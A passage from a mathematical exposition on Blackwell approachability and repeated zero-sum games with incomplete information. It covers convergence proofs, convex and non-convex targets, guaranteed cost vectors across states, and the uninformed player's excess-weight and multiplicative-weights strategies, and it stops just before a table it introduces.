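The quantity t² E[d_t²] therefore grows by at most 4M² per stage. After one stage it is at most 4M², because the condition applied at z = g_1 shows that C comes within 2M of g_1. After t stages it is at most 4M²t, and so

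E[d_t] ≤ √E[d_t²] ≤ 2M/√t.

Renault's survey gives this proof with the players' roles exchanged. The accumulated error, which is t times the distance, grows at most on the order of √t, like a random walk, so the distance tends to zero. If player 1 could keep the cross term positive, the error could grow in proportion to t, and the average might never get close to the target set.

Renault's one-dimensional illustration has target 0 and involves no game. If each new term in a bounded sequence of numbers is zero or has the opposite sign to the average so far (any term is allowed when that average is zero), then the averages tend to zero.

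The order 1/√t is the best possible in general. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the players match and −1 when they do not, and the target is 0. If player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose an action at every stage, the payoffs are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever player 2 does. The expected distance of the average payoff from 0 is then about 0.8/√t, compared with a bound of 2/√t. But the bound can be very loose in a particular game. After 100 stages of the copying game, the bound on the expected distance from the diagonal is 0.28, while the actual distance is at most 0.007.

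A small expected distance at each late stage would still allow rare excursions that recur forever. To rule them out, add to the squared distance all the increases that later stages could still bring:

e_t = d_t² + 4M² (1/(t+1)² + 1/(t+2)² + …).

By the inequality above, the expected value of e_{t+1} given the past is at most e_t, so the sequence e_t is a supermartingale. A nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability one. Since E[e_t] is at most 8M²/t, which tends to zero, the limit of e_t must be zero, and d_t therefore tends to zero with probability one.

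A standard inequality for such sequences also shows that, whatever player 1 does, the probability that the distance reaches η at stage t or later is at most 8M²/(η²t). With M = 1, for example, the probability that the distance from C reaches 0.1 at stage 80,000 or later is at most 1%. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, gives the same bound for B-sets in general and one that falls exponentially in t for convex targets.

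Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin (2009) point out in *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games* that the strategy still works if player 2 learns only the current average after each stage. The block strategies of the previous section, by contrast, could require a separate mixed column for every sequence of rows.

### Convex targets and the minimax theorem

Checking the nearest-point condition at every point outside C can be laborious. For convex sets, which contain the whole segment between any two of their points, there are simpler tests. If C is closed and convex, these four statements are equivalent:

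- C is a B-set for player 2.
- Player 2 can approach C.
- For every mixed row x there is a mixed column y with g(x, y) in C.
- Player 2 can approach every half-space that contains C.

The third statement is the reply condition, in which player 2 chooses y after learning x. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, call this the dual condition and call the nearest-point strategy the primal one.

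The convergence proof showed that player 2 can approach a B-set. Now suppose the reply condition fails, so that for some mixed row x*, no reply y puts g(x*, y) in C. If player 1 plays x* at every stage, then by the law of large numbers the average vector approaches the set of all g(x*, y), however player 2 plays. That set is closed, bounded and disjoint from C, so it lies at a positive distance from C, and player 1 can exclude C. Therefore, if player 2 can approach C, the reply condition must hold.

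It remains to get from replies back to the nearest-point condition. Take z outside C, with nearest point π. Because C is convex, all of it lies on the far side of the hyperplane at π, which means that ⟨c, z − π⟩ ≤ ⟨π, z − π⟩ for every c in C. Now collapse the vectors to single numbers by giving each pair of actions the payoff ⟨g(i, j), z − π⟩, which player 2 wants to keep low. Against any mixed row x, the promised reply puts g(x, y) in C and so holds this payoff to at most ⟨π, z − π⟩. Hence

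max over x of min over y of ⟨g(x, y), z − π⟩ ≤ ⟨π, z − π⟩.

By the minimax theorem, we can swap the maximum and the minimum. So a single y keeps the payoff at or below ⟨π, z − π⟩ against every x, which is the nearest-point condition.

The half-space test works similarly. If player 2 can approach C, the same strategy approaches any larger set, including every half-space that contains C. Conversely, suppose player 2 can approach all those half-spaces. One of them is bounded by the hyperplane at π. Because player 2 can approach it, the collapsed game has a value of at most ⟨π, z − π⟩, and an optimal mixed column of that game is the y we need.

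The minimax theorem is used when player 2 can no longer move second. Telgarsky isolates this step by studying games in which the theorem may fail. There, a version of the geometric condition still characterises the approachable sets, but being able to reply well to a known x no longer guarantees that player 2 can choose well before x is known. Even in ordinary games, the order of moves can be reversed only for half-spaces. In the copying game, for example, player 2 can land on the diagonal in one stage by choosing y = x if x is known, but no single y lands there against every x. Blackwell's strategy therefore aims at one half-space at a time and chooses a new one as the average moves.

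This also avoids the difficulty that made player 2's attempts to learn from beliefs fail. The reply condition concerns what player 2 could do if x were known, but when it holds, player 2 can reach the target without knowing or estimating x.

Every closed convex set is therefore either approachable by player 2 or excludable by player 1. Blackwell's strategy approaches the set if the reply condition holds. Otherwise, player 1 excludes the set by repeating a mixed row that violates the condition. In the copying game, player 2 cannot approach the point (1/2, 1/2), because player 1 can keep the average at least 1/2 away by playing Bottom forever.

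Perchet notes that deciding in advance whether player 2 can approach a given convex set is NP-hard, even when the set is a single point, so no fast method for all large games is known or expected. Carrying out the strategy takes two computations per stage, a projection onto C and the solution of an ordinary zero-sum matrix game. The game can be solved by linear programming, but Principato and Stoltz warn that the projection can be slow.

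Fortunately, player 2 does not need to know. Let

δ = max over x of min over y of the distance from g(x, y) to C,

which is zero exactly when the reply condition holds. Perchet shows that Blackwell's strategy, aimed at a convex C that player 2 cannot approach, still brings the average to within δ of C, plus an error of order 1/√t. The set of points within δ of C is convex and satisfies the reply condition, so player 2 can approach it. From any point outside this larger set, the nearest point lies in the same direction as the nearest point of C, so the two targets call for the same mixed columns. Player 2 therefore approaches the larger set without computing δ. No strategy can promise a smaller distance, because player 1 can repeat the mixed row that attains the maximum.

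### Targets that are not convex

Without convexity, a set may be neither approachable by one player nor excludable by the other. Telgarsky credits Blackwell's paper with the first examples. Renault gives one in two dimensions, which looks like this when player 2 does the steering:

| Two-segment game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The first coordinate of the average is the share of stages in which player 2 played Right. The second is the share in which player 2 played Right and player 1 played Bottom. The target consists of two vertical segments. The short segment has first coordinate 1/2 and second coordinate between 0 and 1/4. The long segment has first coordinate 1 and second coordinate between 1/4 and 1.

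The reply condition holds. If player 1 plays Bottom with probability x ≤ 1/2, player 2 can play each column with probability 1/2 and get (1/2, x/2), which is on the short segment. If x > 1/2, player 2 can play Right and get (1, x), which is on the long segment.

Player 1 cannot exclude the target, because if player 2 knows in advance that the average will be inspected at stage t, player 2 can put it in the target at that stage whatever player 1 does. Let t be even. Player 2 plays Right for the first t/2 stages and counts how often player 1 plays Bottom. If the count is at most t/4, player 2 plays Left from then on, and the average at stage t is on the short segment. If the count is higher, player 2 keeps playing Right, and the average at stage t is on the long segment.

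But player 2 cannot approach the target either, since that requires a single strategy that works at all late stages. Suppose player 2 had such a strategy and player 1 played Top at every stage up to some large stage N. The second coordinate of the average would then be 0, so the average could be near the target only at the bottom of the short segment. With high probability, player 2 must therefore have played Right in about half of the first N stages.

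Player 1 now switches to Bottom until stage 3N. After the switch, each play of Right adds equally to both coordinates, so at stage 3N the second coordinate is about 1/6 less than the first. If the first coordinate is 1/2, the second is about 1/3, which is above the top of the short segment. The first coordinate cannot exceed about 5/6, because player 2 played Left in half of the first N stages. The average at stage 3N is therefore at least about 0.059 from the target, whatever player 2 does after the switch.

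Player 1 can repeat this whenever the average returns to the short segment. Telgarsky calls such a set avoidable, meaning that the opponent can push the average a fixed distance away at arbitrarily late stages without necessarily keeping it there. With this weaker goal for the opponent, every set is again either approachable or avoidable, provided the minimax theorem applies.

Being a B-set is sufficient for approachability but not necessary, since player 2 can also approach any set that contains one. Spinat proved in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Approachability* that player 2 can approach a closed set if and only if it contains a B-set. Hou found an earlier version of this characterisation in 1971.

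Perchet sketches the proof. If player 2 can approach C, then C has a smallest closed and bounded subset that player 2 can approach. Suppose this subset violated the nearest-point condition at one of its points, e. Player 1 could then drive the average a fixed distance away from the subset whenever the average came close to e late in the game. A successful strategy of player 2 must therefore almost always keep the average away from e late in the game. But then player 2 could also approach the subset with a small neighbourhood of e removed, which contradicts the assumption that the subset was the smallest.

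Restating the nearest-point condition in terms of points in the set, following As Soulaimani and colleagues, makes the theorem easier to apply to the two-segment game. Let e be a point of the set and p a direction such that e is still the set's nearest point after a short step from e along p. The condition requires player 2 to have a mixed column y with ⟨p, g(x, y) − e⟩ ≤ 0 for every x, so that player 1 cannot push the average out of the set in that direction.

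Suppose a non-empty closed part of the two-segment target includes some of the short segment. Let e = (1/2, v) be its highest point there and let p = (−1, 1). When player 1 plays Bottom, the vector is (0, 0) or (1, 1), depending on player 2's column. The inner product is 1/2 − v in both cases, which is at least 1/4, so the condition fails. If the part lies entirely in the long segment, let e = (1, w) be its lowest point and let p = (0, −1). When player 1 plays Top, the inner product is w, which is also at least 1/4, so the condition fails again. The target therefore contains no B-set, which confirms, by Spinat's theorem, that player 2 cannot approach it.

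Player 2's success at a known stage t is an instance of weak approachability, which Blackwell also introduced. Player 2 can weakly approach C if, for every ε > 0, there is a stage T such that for every t ≥ T player 2 has some strategy with E[d_t] ≤ ε against every σ. The strategy may depend on t, as it did in the two-segment game, where player 2 had to know when half the time was up. Weak exclusion likewise allows player 1's strategy to depend on t.

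Blackwell conjectured that this restores the dichotomy for all sets, so that every set is either weakly approachable by one player or weakly excludable by the other. Vieille proved the conjecture in *Weak Approachability* (1992). The proof replaces the long game of known length with a continuous-time game of fixed duration, in which the players' mixed actions control the velocity of a point. That game has a value, and the value determines which player can succeed when the number of stages is large.

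Knowing the horizon does not let player 2 approach any additional convex sets. If the reply condition fails, player 1 can keep the average away from the target at every late stage by repeating one mixed row, even if player 2 has known from the start which stage is the last.

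## Which guarantees can be held in all states together

To apply Blackwell's theorem, player 2 treats the state tables as a single table of vectors. Each row i and column j produce the vector

g(i, j) = (G^k(i, j)) for k in K,

with one coordinate per state. The average vector ḡ_t is then the list of running tallies divided by t. Since player 2 cannot tell which coordinate records the actual costs, the natural target is the orthant of l, the set of vectors that are at most l in every coordinate.

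Player 2 can guarantee l if, for every ε > 0, there are a strategy τ and a length T_0 such that

γ_T^k(σ^k, τ) ≤ l_k + ε

for every state k, every T ≥ T_0 and every plan σ^k of player 1. Player 1 may follow a different plan in each state, whereas in Blackwell's game there is only one stream of rows. This makes no difference to player 2. A strategy that approaches the orthant does so against every plan, so in state k it does so against σ^k and keeps coordinate k within its bound.

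Write l·q for the weighted sum Σ_k q_k l_k. The central result is that player 2 can guarantee l if and only if

l·q ≥ u(q) for every probability vector q.

Hart attributes this result to Blackwell and to Aumann and Maschler's 1966 report. Pei (2021), in *Repeated Incomplete Information Games without Discounting*, presents it as a minimax theorem for a player with several objectives. With a single state, it reduces to the ordinary fact that player 2 can keep the cost at or below l exactly when l is at least the value of the table.

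With two states, one can check the condition on the graph of u. A straight line from height l_b at the left end, where state b is certain, to height l_a at the right end, where state a is certain, has height l·q at q. Player 2 can guarantee (l_a, l_b) exactly when this line never passes below the graph.

### Proof in both directions

Suppose first that the condition holds. The orthant of l is convex, so by the half-space test it is enough to show that player 2 can approach every half-space containing it. A half-space consists of the vectors z with Σ_k w_k z_k ≤ c, for some weights w_k and number c. If it contains the orthant, no weight is negative, because each coordinate can be arbitrarily low in the orthant and a negative weight would make the sum arbitrarily large. Dividing the inequality by the total weight turns w into a probability vector q. The tightest half-space with these weights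 has c = l·q, and its boundary passes through l.

To approach this half-space, player 2 only has to limit the long-run average of one number, Σ_k q_k G^k(i, j). This number is the entry of the average game G(q) at row i and column j, so player 2 can keep its long-run average at or below l·q exactly when u(q) ≤ l·q. *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2018) derives the theorem in this form, with one half-space and one ordinary zero-sum game for each q.

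The same paper gives the distance from a vector z to the orthant as

√( Σ_k max(z_k − l_k, 0)² ),

so no coordinate can exceed its bound by more than the distance. If M bounds the length of every vector in the table, Blackwell's strategy therefore keeps the expected average cost in each state k at or below l_k + 2M/√T, for every T.

Suppose the condition fails at some q, and let δ = u(q) − l·q > 0. Player 1 can play an optimal mixed row of G(q) at every stage, whatever the state. Because the rows do not depend on the state, player 2's columns have the same distribution in every state, and the average of the expected costs across states, weighted by q, is at least u(q) per stage. The same weighted average of the bounds is only u(q) − δ, so after T stages the expected average cost must exceed its bound by at least δ in some state. This state may depend on T and on player 2's strategy, but there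 are finitely many states, so in at least one of them the excess recurs for arbitrarily large T, and player 2 cannot guarantee l.

The vector q in this argument can be any set of weights at which the proposed guarantee is too low, not just the prior. Hart states the negative half as a claim that for any strategy of player 2, player 1 has a reply that breaks the bound in at least one state. The proof shows the stronger result that a single way of playing, chosen before player 1 knows anything about player 2's strategy, works against every strategy.

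Player 2 cannot guarantee the vector (0.2, 0.3) in the diagonal game, even though with an even prior its expected cost is 1/4, the same as that of (1/4, 1/4). At q = 0.55 the line has height 0.245, which is below u(q) = 0.2475. If player 1 plays Top with probability 0.45 at every stage, which is optimal in G(0.55), and player 2 plays Left in a share y of the stages, the average cost is 0.45y in state a and 0.55(1 − y) in state b. The first stays within 0.2 only if y is at most about 0.444, and the second stays within 0.3 only if y is at least about 0.455, so no share satisfies both bounds.

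### The value theorem from player 2's side

Each q contributes one linear inequality, and the guarantees are the vectors that satisfy all of them. The set of guarantees is therefore closed and convex; the earlier coin-tossing argument also showed convexity. When q puts all its weight on state k, the inequality requires l_k to be at least the value of table k, so no guarantee is better in any state than what player 2 could secure there by knowing the state. Since the set is closed and these values bound it from below, every guarantee lies on or above an efficient one, which can be found by minimising the sum of the coordinates among the guarantees that are nowhere higher than the original.

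The prior p first matters when player 2 chooses among the guarantees by minimising the expected value p·l. For every guarantee l, the function l·q is linear in q and nowhere below u. It is therefore concave, so it is also nowhere below cav u, which gives p·l ≥ cav u(p).

Some guarantee attains this bound. Because cav u is concave, there is a hyperplane (with two states, a straight line) that touches its graph at p and never passes below it. Let l_k be the height of this hyperplane at the point where state k is certain. Then

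l·p = cav u(p), and l·q ≥ cav u(q) ≥ u(q) for every q.

The second part is the condition of the theorem, so player 2 can guarantee l. The first part then makes the expected cost at most cav u(p) + 2M/√T. A vector that satisfies both parts is called a supporting vector at p. Conversely, every guarantee that minimises the expected cost is a supporting vector at p. Player 1 can secure cav u(p) by splitting the prior, so the value of the game lies between cav u(p) and cav u(p) + 2M/√T.

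Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, was the first to construct an optimal strategy for player 2 in the infinite game along these lines. Mannor and colleagues credit the same paper with a proof that a supporting vector exists at every prior, including priors that give some states probability zero. The earlier proof with blocks used the minimax theorem for a game of T stages, which showed that player 2's strategy exists but not how to construct it. Here player 2 can read the target off the graph of cav u and reach it with Blackwell's strategy, which the next section works through stage by stage.

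The supporting vector also removes the need to follow player 1's disclosures. Suppose player 1 splits the prior optimally into beliefs q^s with weights λ_s. Then

Σ_s λ_s (l·q^s − u(q^s)) = l·p − cav u(p) = 0.

The terms sum to zero and none is negative, so each is zero, and l is still a supporting vector at each q^s. Even after learning the correct belief following an optimal split, player 2 would lose nothing by keeping the same target.

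### The two frontiers

In the diagonal game, cav u(p) = p(1 − p), which has slope 1 − 2p. The tangent at p has height p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p² at the left end and p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)² at the right end. The optimal guarantee at prior p is therefore

l = ( (1 − p)², p² ).

As p runs from 0 to 1, this vector traces the whole frontier, which is the curve

√l_a + √l_b = 1.

An even prior gives (1/4, 1/4), and p = 1/5 gives the vector (16/25, 1/25) used earlier. The less likely state always has the higher bound. At the vector for a given p, lowering the bound in state a by a small amount raises the bound in state b by p/(1 − p) times as much. When p = 1/5, the bound in state b rises by only 1/4 as much, but state b is four times as likely, so the two changes cancel in expectation.

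The formula also shows what a mistaken prior costs. If player 2 aims at the vector for p but the true probability of state a is q, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the value at the true prior, so the mistake increases the loss by the square of the error. An error of 0.1 in the probability increases it by 0.01.

The three-column game has a frontier with corners. Its cav u is min(4p, 1, 4(1 − p)), which consists of three straight pieces, and a line lies above all of it if it does so at p = 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. The infinite list of inequalities therefore shrinks to four:

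l_a ≥ 0, l_b ≥ 0, l_a + 3l_b ≥ 4, 3l_a + l_b ≥ 4.

The frontier is the broken line from (0, 4) to (1, 1) to (4, 0). The optimal vectors depend on the prior as follows.

| Probability of state a | Expected cost | Optimal guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/4 | 4p | (4, 0) |
| Exactly 1/4 | 1 | All points from (4, 0) to (1, 1) |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Exactly 3/4 | 1 | All points from (1, 1) to (0, 4) |
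| Between 3/4 and 1 | 4(1 − p) | (0, 4) |

Where cav u has a kink, many lines touch it at the same point, so player 2 has many optimal guarantees for that prior. At p = 1/4, for example, (4, 0), (5/2, 1/2) and (1, 1) all give an expected loss of 1. Player 2 might then choose among them based on the direction in which the prior is more likely to be wrong. The expected loss from (1, 1) is 1 whatever the true probability of state a, while the expected loss from (4, 0) is 1.2 if that probability is 0.3 and 0.8 if it is 0.2.

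Where cav u is straight, the same line touches it along the whole stretch, so a single guarantee is optimal for many priors. Player 2 can use (1, 1) knowing only that the prior lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Player 1 gains by a partial leak over the same stretch. The leak moves the belief to 1/4 or 3/4, and (1, 1) is optimal at both.

The frontier can also be a single point. This happens exactly when cav u is linear, because the heights of its graph where the state is certain are then the values of the separate tables, and no guarantee can be lower than these in any coordinate. Player 2 then faces no trade-off and loses nothing by not knowing the state. In the harmless game, where player 1 can reveal the state freely, the frontier is the point (0, 0).

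Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2016), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses*, point out that with three or more states a frontier of this general kind need not be closed, because a sequence of efficient vectors can converge to a guarantee that is not efficient.

### Finding a supporting vector numerically

In larger games there may be no formula for u. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) computes u by linear programming at each point of an evenly spaced grid of probability vectors. A second linear program approximates cav u(p) by maximising the weighted average of u over grid points, with weights chosen so that the points average to the prior p. The dual of that program finds player 2's vector l directly, by minimising p·l subject to l·q ≥ u(q) at every grid point q.

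For a fixed number of states, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the accuracy, but it grows quickly with the number of states. A grid with steps of 1/100 has 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five. Gilpin and Sandholm do not expect an exact method of this type, because Aumann and Maschler found a game in which player 1's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities, and a linear program with rational data always has a rational solution.

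A vector that passes at every grid point may still fail between grid points. In the diagonal game, (0.2, 0.3) passes at q = 0, 1/2 and 1, but it has a largest shortfall of 0.0025 at q = 0.55. Adding the largest shortfall to every bound raises the line by that amount everywhere and makes the vector a true guarantee. Here the result is (0.2025, 0.3025), the efficient vector for p = 0.55.

### What player 2 gains by reacting

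A player 2 who ignores the rows and plays Left with probability y at every stage of the diagonal game secures the vector (y, 1 − y), as before. In the three-column game, Top is the worst row in state a and Bottom is the worst row in state b. If player 2 plays Left, Middle and Right with probabilities y_L, y_M and y_R, the worst costs are

4y_L + 2y_R in state a, and 4y_M + 2y_R in state b.

Fixed mixtures of columns secure the line l_a + l_b = 1 in the diagonal game and the line l_a + l_b = 4 in the three-column game.

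In both games the line and the frontier share their end points, where player 2 protects one state completely by playing a single column forever. Between the ends the frontier is lower, and the gap is what player 2 gains by reacting to player 1's rows. When the two bounds are equal, reacting lowers them from 1/2 to 1/4 in the diagonal game and from 2 to 1 in the three-column game. Player 2 would not get below the lines by varying the columns over time without reacting to the rows, because in each state player 1 could repeat the row that is worst for player 2 given the average mix of columns. Player 2 would then lose as much as by playing that mix at every stage.

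The lowest expected cost from a fixed mixed column is also the value v_1(p) of the one-stage game, by Renault's formula for T-stage values with T = 1. In the diagonal game this is min(p, 1 − p), which exceeds p(1 − p) at every prior strictly between 0 and 1, so player 2 gains by reacting. In the three-column game, however, v_1(p) = min(4p, 4(1 − p)), which equals cav u(p) whenever one state has probability 3/4 or more. Player 2 can then play Left forever if state b is the likely one, or Middle forever if state a is, and no strategy that reacts to player 1's moves has a lower long-run expected cost.

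An example from Mannor and colleagues makes the gap as stark as possible. In the terminology used here it looks like this, with the cost in state a first:

| Mismatch game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Bottom | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

If player 1 plays Bottom in a share r of the stages and player 2 plays Right in a share s, the average vector is (r − s, s − r). A fixed mixed column with probability y of Right secures only (1 − y, y), so the two bounds again sum to 1. But u is zero everywhere in this game, and the frontier is the single point (0, 0). Player 2 can reach it with the counting rule from the copying game, which keeps the two shares within 1/t of each other. Reacting to player 1's play therefore removes the entire disadvantage of not knowing the state, even though no fixed column is safe in both states.

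### Priors with zeros, and no prior at all

As in the earlier single-row example, minimising the expected cost alone can leave player 2 with an inefficient guarantee if the prior rules out some states. For some protection in case the prior is wrong, player 2 can first minimise the expected cost and then, among the vectors that attain that minimum, minimise the sum of the bounds in the excluded states. The result is always efficient. A vector that dominated it would have the same expected cost, and hence the same bounds in the states that the prior allows, so its sum over the excluded states would be smaller, which the second step rules out.

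Player 2 may have no prior over the states. *Asymptotically efficient adaptive strategies in repeated games. (2). Asymptotic optimality* (1996) studies an uninformed player in a related model with random rewards. That player looks for the best worst-case total over all states of nature, in what the abstract calls "a strong non-Bayesian sense". The corresponding choice in this game is the guarantee whose largest coordinate is smallest.

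By the theorem, the smallest possible worst cost is the maximum of u. If every coordinate of a guarantee is at most c, player 2 can also guarantee the vector (c, …, c), which satisfies the condition exactly when c ≥ u(q) for every q. The smallest worst cost is 1/4 in the diagonal game, with the guarantee (1/4, 1/4), and 1 in the three-column game, with the guarantee (1, 1). Player 2 is in effect preparing for the prior most favourable to player 1. If several guarantees have the same largest coordinate, player 2 should choose an efficient one.

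This rule can give strange results when payoffs in one state are high for reasons that player 2 cannot influence. Adding 1 to every entry of state a in the diagonal game moves the frontier to the vectors ((1 − p)² + 1, p²). Among these, (1, 1) has the smallest maximum coordinate. Player 2 reaches it by playing Right forever, which gives up all protection in state b to lower the payoff in state a by at most a fraction of a unit.

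An alternative is to minimise the largest excess over what player 2 would pay if the state were known. Let w_k be the value of table k. By the same argument, the smallest excess that player 2 can hold in every state is

max over q of ( u(q) − Σ_k q_k w_k ),

the greatest height of u above the flat surface through its values at the certain states. In the modified game this is 1/4, and the chosen vector is (5/4, 1/4), which is the old (1/4, 1/4) with the unavoidable charge added. If player 2 could go bankrupt in the expensive state, the first rule may still be the right one. Otherwise the second seems more sensible, since it does not let a charge that no strategy can change decide how player 2 plays.

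## How the uninformed player plays, stage by stage

Before play starts, player 2 chooses a supporting vector l at the prior, as the previous section described. After each stage, player 2 calculates the average loss that each state would have produced so far and compares these averages with l. Player 2 then uses one ordinary zero-sum table to choose the next column.

### The excess-weight rule

Let c_k be the average of G^k(i, j) over the rows and columns played so far. At each stage player 2 does the following:

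1. For each state k, compute the excess e_k = max(c_k − l_k, 0).
2. If every excess is zero, play any column.
3. Otherwise, divide each excess by their sum to get weights, q_k = e_k / Σ_m e_m.
4. Play an optimal mixed column of the average game G(q).

This is Blackwell's strategy with the orthant of l as the target. The nearest point π of the orthant is found by capping each coordinate, so π_k = min(c_k, l_k), and the direction from π to the current average is the vector of excesses. If y is an optimal column of G(q), then for every mixed row x

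Σ_k q_k G^k(x, y) ≤ u(q) ≤ l·q.

The second inequality is the condition that lets the uninformed player guarantee l. Since q_k is positive only where π_k = l_k, the right-hand side equals π·q, so the nearest-point condition holds. By the bound proved earlier, the expected average cost in state k after t stages is at most l_k + 2M/√t.

In the diagonal game, player 2's optimal strategy in G(q) is to play Left with probability 1 − q, where q is the weight on state a. Suppose that l = (1/4, 1/4) and that the average costs so far are 0.35 in state a and 0.30 in state b. These exceed l by 0.10 and 0.05, so q = 2/3 and player 2 plays Left with probability 1/3. Whichever row player 1 chooses, the expected weighted cost of the next stage is 2/9, which is below 1/4.

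The prior affects play only through l. Suppose the average costs in the diagonal game are 0.3 in state a and 0.2 in state b. An even prior gives l = (1/4, 1/4), so only state a has an excess and player 2 plays Right. A prior probability of 1/5 on state a gives l = (16/25, 1/25), so only state b has an excess and player 2 plays Left. Player 2 acts differently after the same history because the limits on average cost in each state differ between the two vectors.

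### The three-column game with l = (1, 1)

For priors between 1/4 and 3/4, the optimal guarantee in the three-column game is (1, 1). Let q be state a's share of the total excess. The cheapest column in G(q) follows from the formula u(q) = min( 4q, 4(1 − q), |4q − 2| ), whose terms are the highest costs of Left, Middle and Right:

| State a's share of the excess | Column | Highest weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
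| Above 3/4 | Middle | 4(1 − q), which is below 1 |
| From 1/4 to 3/4 | Right | \|4q − 2\|, which is at most 1 |
| Below 1/4 | Left | 4q, which is below 1 |

Both coordinates of l are 1, so l·q = 1 for every q, and each case satisfies the required inequality. Player 2 does not have to randomise in this game. At a share of exactly 1/4 or 3/4, two columns are equally good.

Suppose player 1 plays Top at every stage and player 2 plays Right whenever there is no excess.

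| Stage | Column | Cost in (a, b) | Average so far | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | 1 in state a |
| 2 | Middle | (0, 4) | (1, 1) | None |
| 3 | Right | (2, −2) | (4/3, 0) | 1/3 in state a |
| 4 | Middle | (0, 4) | (1, 1) | None |

The pattern continues. The average is exactly (1, 1) after every even stage, and after every odd stage t it has an excess of 1/t in state a.

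Player 1 cannot do better with any other sequence of rows. To see this, let the balance of state k be its total cost so far minus t·l_k, so a positive balance is t times the excess. When the balances are (0, 0), player 2 plays Right, which changes them to (1, −3) if player 1 plays Top and to (−3, 1) if player 1 plays Bottom. Player 2 then returns the balances to (0, 0) by playing Middle in the first case, which adds (−1, 3), or Left in the second, which adds (3, −1).

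The strategy therefore repeats two stages. Player 2 plays Right, then plays Middle if player 1 chose Top or Left if player 1 chose Bottom. If the state is a, player 1 can either gain 2 and then 0, or lose 2 and then gain 4, so the average is 1 in both cases. The general bound allows an excess of 8/√t, since the longest vector in the table has length 4, but here the excess is never more than 1/t.

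Player 2 uses the intermediate weights after a bad start. Suppose player 2 plays Left at the first two stages. The balances are then (6, −2), so state a has all the excess and player 2 plays Middle, which gives (5, 1). State a's share is 5/6, still above 3/4, so player 2 plays Middle again and reaches (4, 4). The excess is now evenly split, so player 2 plays Right. If player 1 plays Top at that stage, the balances become (5, 1) and player 2 plays Middle next. If player 1 plays Bottom, they become (1, 5) and player 2 plays Left next. In both cases the balances return to (4, 4), so they stay bounded as the number of stages grows, and the average cost tends to (1, 1).

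The first Left was allowed, because there was no excess before play began, but the second broke the rule. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* bounds the effect of such errors. If player 2's choice violates the weighted inequality at no more than m stages, the bound on the distance from the target grows by a factor of √(1 + 2m). One bad stage therefore multiplies the bound by √3, and the distance still tends to zero.

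### Why the weights are not beliefs

The vector q has the form of a probability distribution over states, and player 2 uses it exactly as a player with belief q would in a one-stage game. But q shows in which states costs have been too high, not which state is likely. In the run against constant Top, state a has all the weight after stages 1 and 3, and there are no weights after stages 2 and 4. A belief could not change this way, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1.

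Player 2's own actions also affect q. If player 2 plays Left in the three-column game, the balance of state a rises by 3 whatever player 1 does, even though this choice reveals nothing about the state. Conversely, a row that player 1 would play only in state b may leave all the weight on state a.

The excess-weight rule uses only the tables, l, and the observed moves, so player 2 does not have to guess player 1's strategy. Player 2 needs to remember one running total per state and the number of stages.

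### Multiplicative weights over the states

Projection onto the orthant controls the Euclidean distance, which combines the excesses in all the states. *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020) observes that this distance is "seldom the exact quantity of interest" in online learning. Player 2 cares about the excess in each state separately, so a bound on the largest one is enough, and exponential weights give such a bound directly.

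At stage t, let player 2 use the mixed column y_t, and let

r_{t,k} = G^k(i_t, y_t) − l_k

be the adjusted cost in state k, averaged over player 2's own randomisation. Let B_{t,k} be the sum of these adjusted costs up to stage t, starting from B_{0,k} = 0. Player 2 chooses a number η > 0, sets

q_{t,k} = exp(η B_{t−1,k}) / Σ_m exp(η B_{t−1,m}),

and plays an optimal mixed column of G(q_t). Every state now has some weight, even if its cost is within its bound, and a higher balance always means a higher weight.

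To bound the balances, let W_t = Σ_k exp(η B_{t,k}), so that W_0 = |K|, the number of states. From one stage to the next,

W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_k q_{t,k} exp(η r_{t,k}).

Let R be the largest difference between the adjusted costs of two states in the same cell of the tables. If all coordinates of l are equal, R is at most the range of the payoffs. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average exponential of a bounded quantity, gives

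W_t / W_{t−1} ≤ exp( η Σ_k q_{t,k} r_{t,k} + η²R²/8 ).

The sum in the exponent is at most u(q_t) − l·q_t, because y_t is optimal in G(q_t), and this is at most zero because l is a guarantee. Each stage therefore multiplies W by at most exp(η²R²/8). Since exp(η B_{T,k}) is one of the terms in W_T, taking logarithms gives, for every state k,

B_{T,k} / T ≤ ln|K| / (ηT) + ηR²/8.

With η = (1/R)√(8 ln|K| / T), the two terms are equal and their sum is

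R √( ln|K| / (2T) ).

This bound holds for every sequence of rows, even if player 1 reacts to the columns that player 2 draws. Player 2 draws each column independently of player 1's current row, so the actual costs equal the averaged ones in expectation. So the expected average cost in state k is at most l_k + R√(ln|K|/(2T)).

This choice of η depends on the length of the game. Player 2 can avoid that by setting η = 4ε/R², where ε is the permitted excess. The second term is then ε/2, and the first is at most ε/2 once T is at least R² ln|K| / (2ε²). The same strategy works at every later stage, as the definition of a guarantee requires.

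Like Bayes' rule, the update multiplies each state's weight by a factor and then rescales. The factor here is exp(η r_{t,k}), which player 2 can compute from the tables. Bayes' rule would instead use the probability that player 1 plays the observed row in that state, which player 2 does not know.

### How the two rules depend on the number of states

Suppose all costs lie between 0 and 1 and the coordinates of l are equal. A cost vector can then be as long as √|K|, so the general bound for projection is 2√(|K|/T), while the bound for multiplicative weights is at most √(ln|K|/(2T)). The table shows how many stages are enough, by these bounds, to limit the excess in every state to 0.1.

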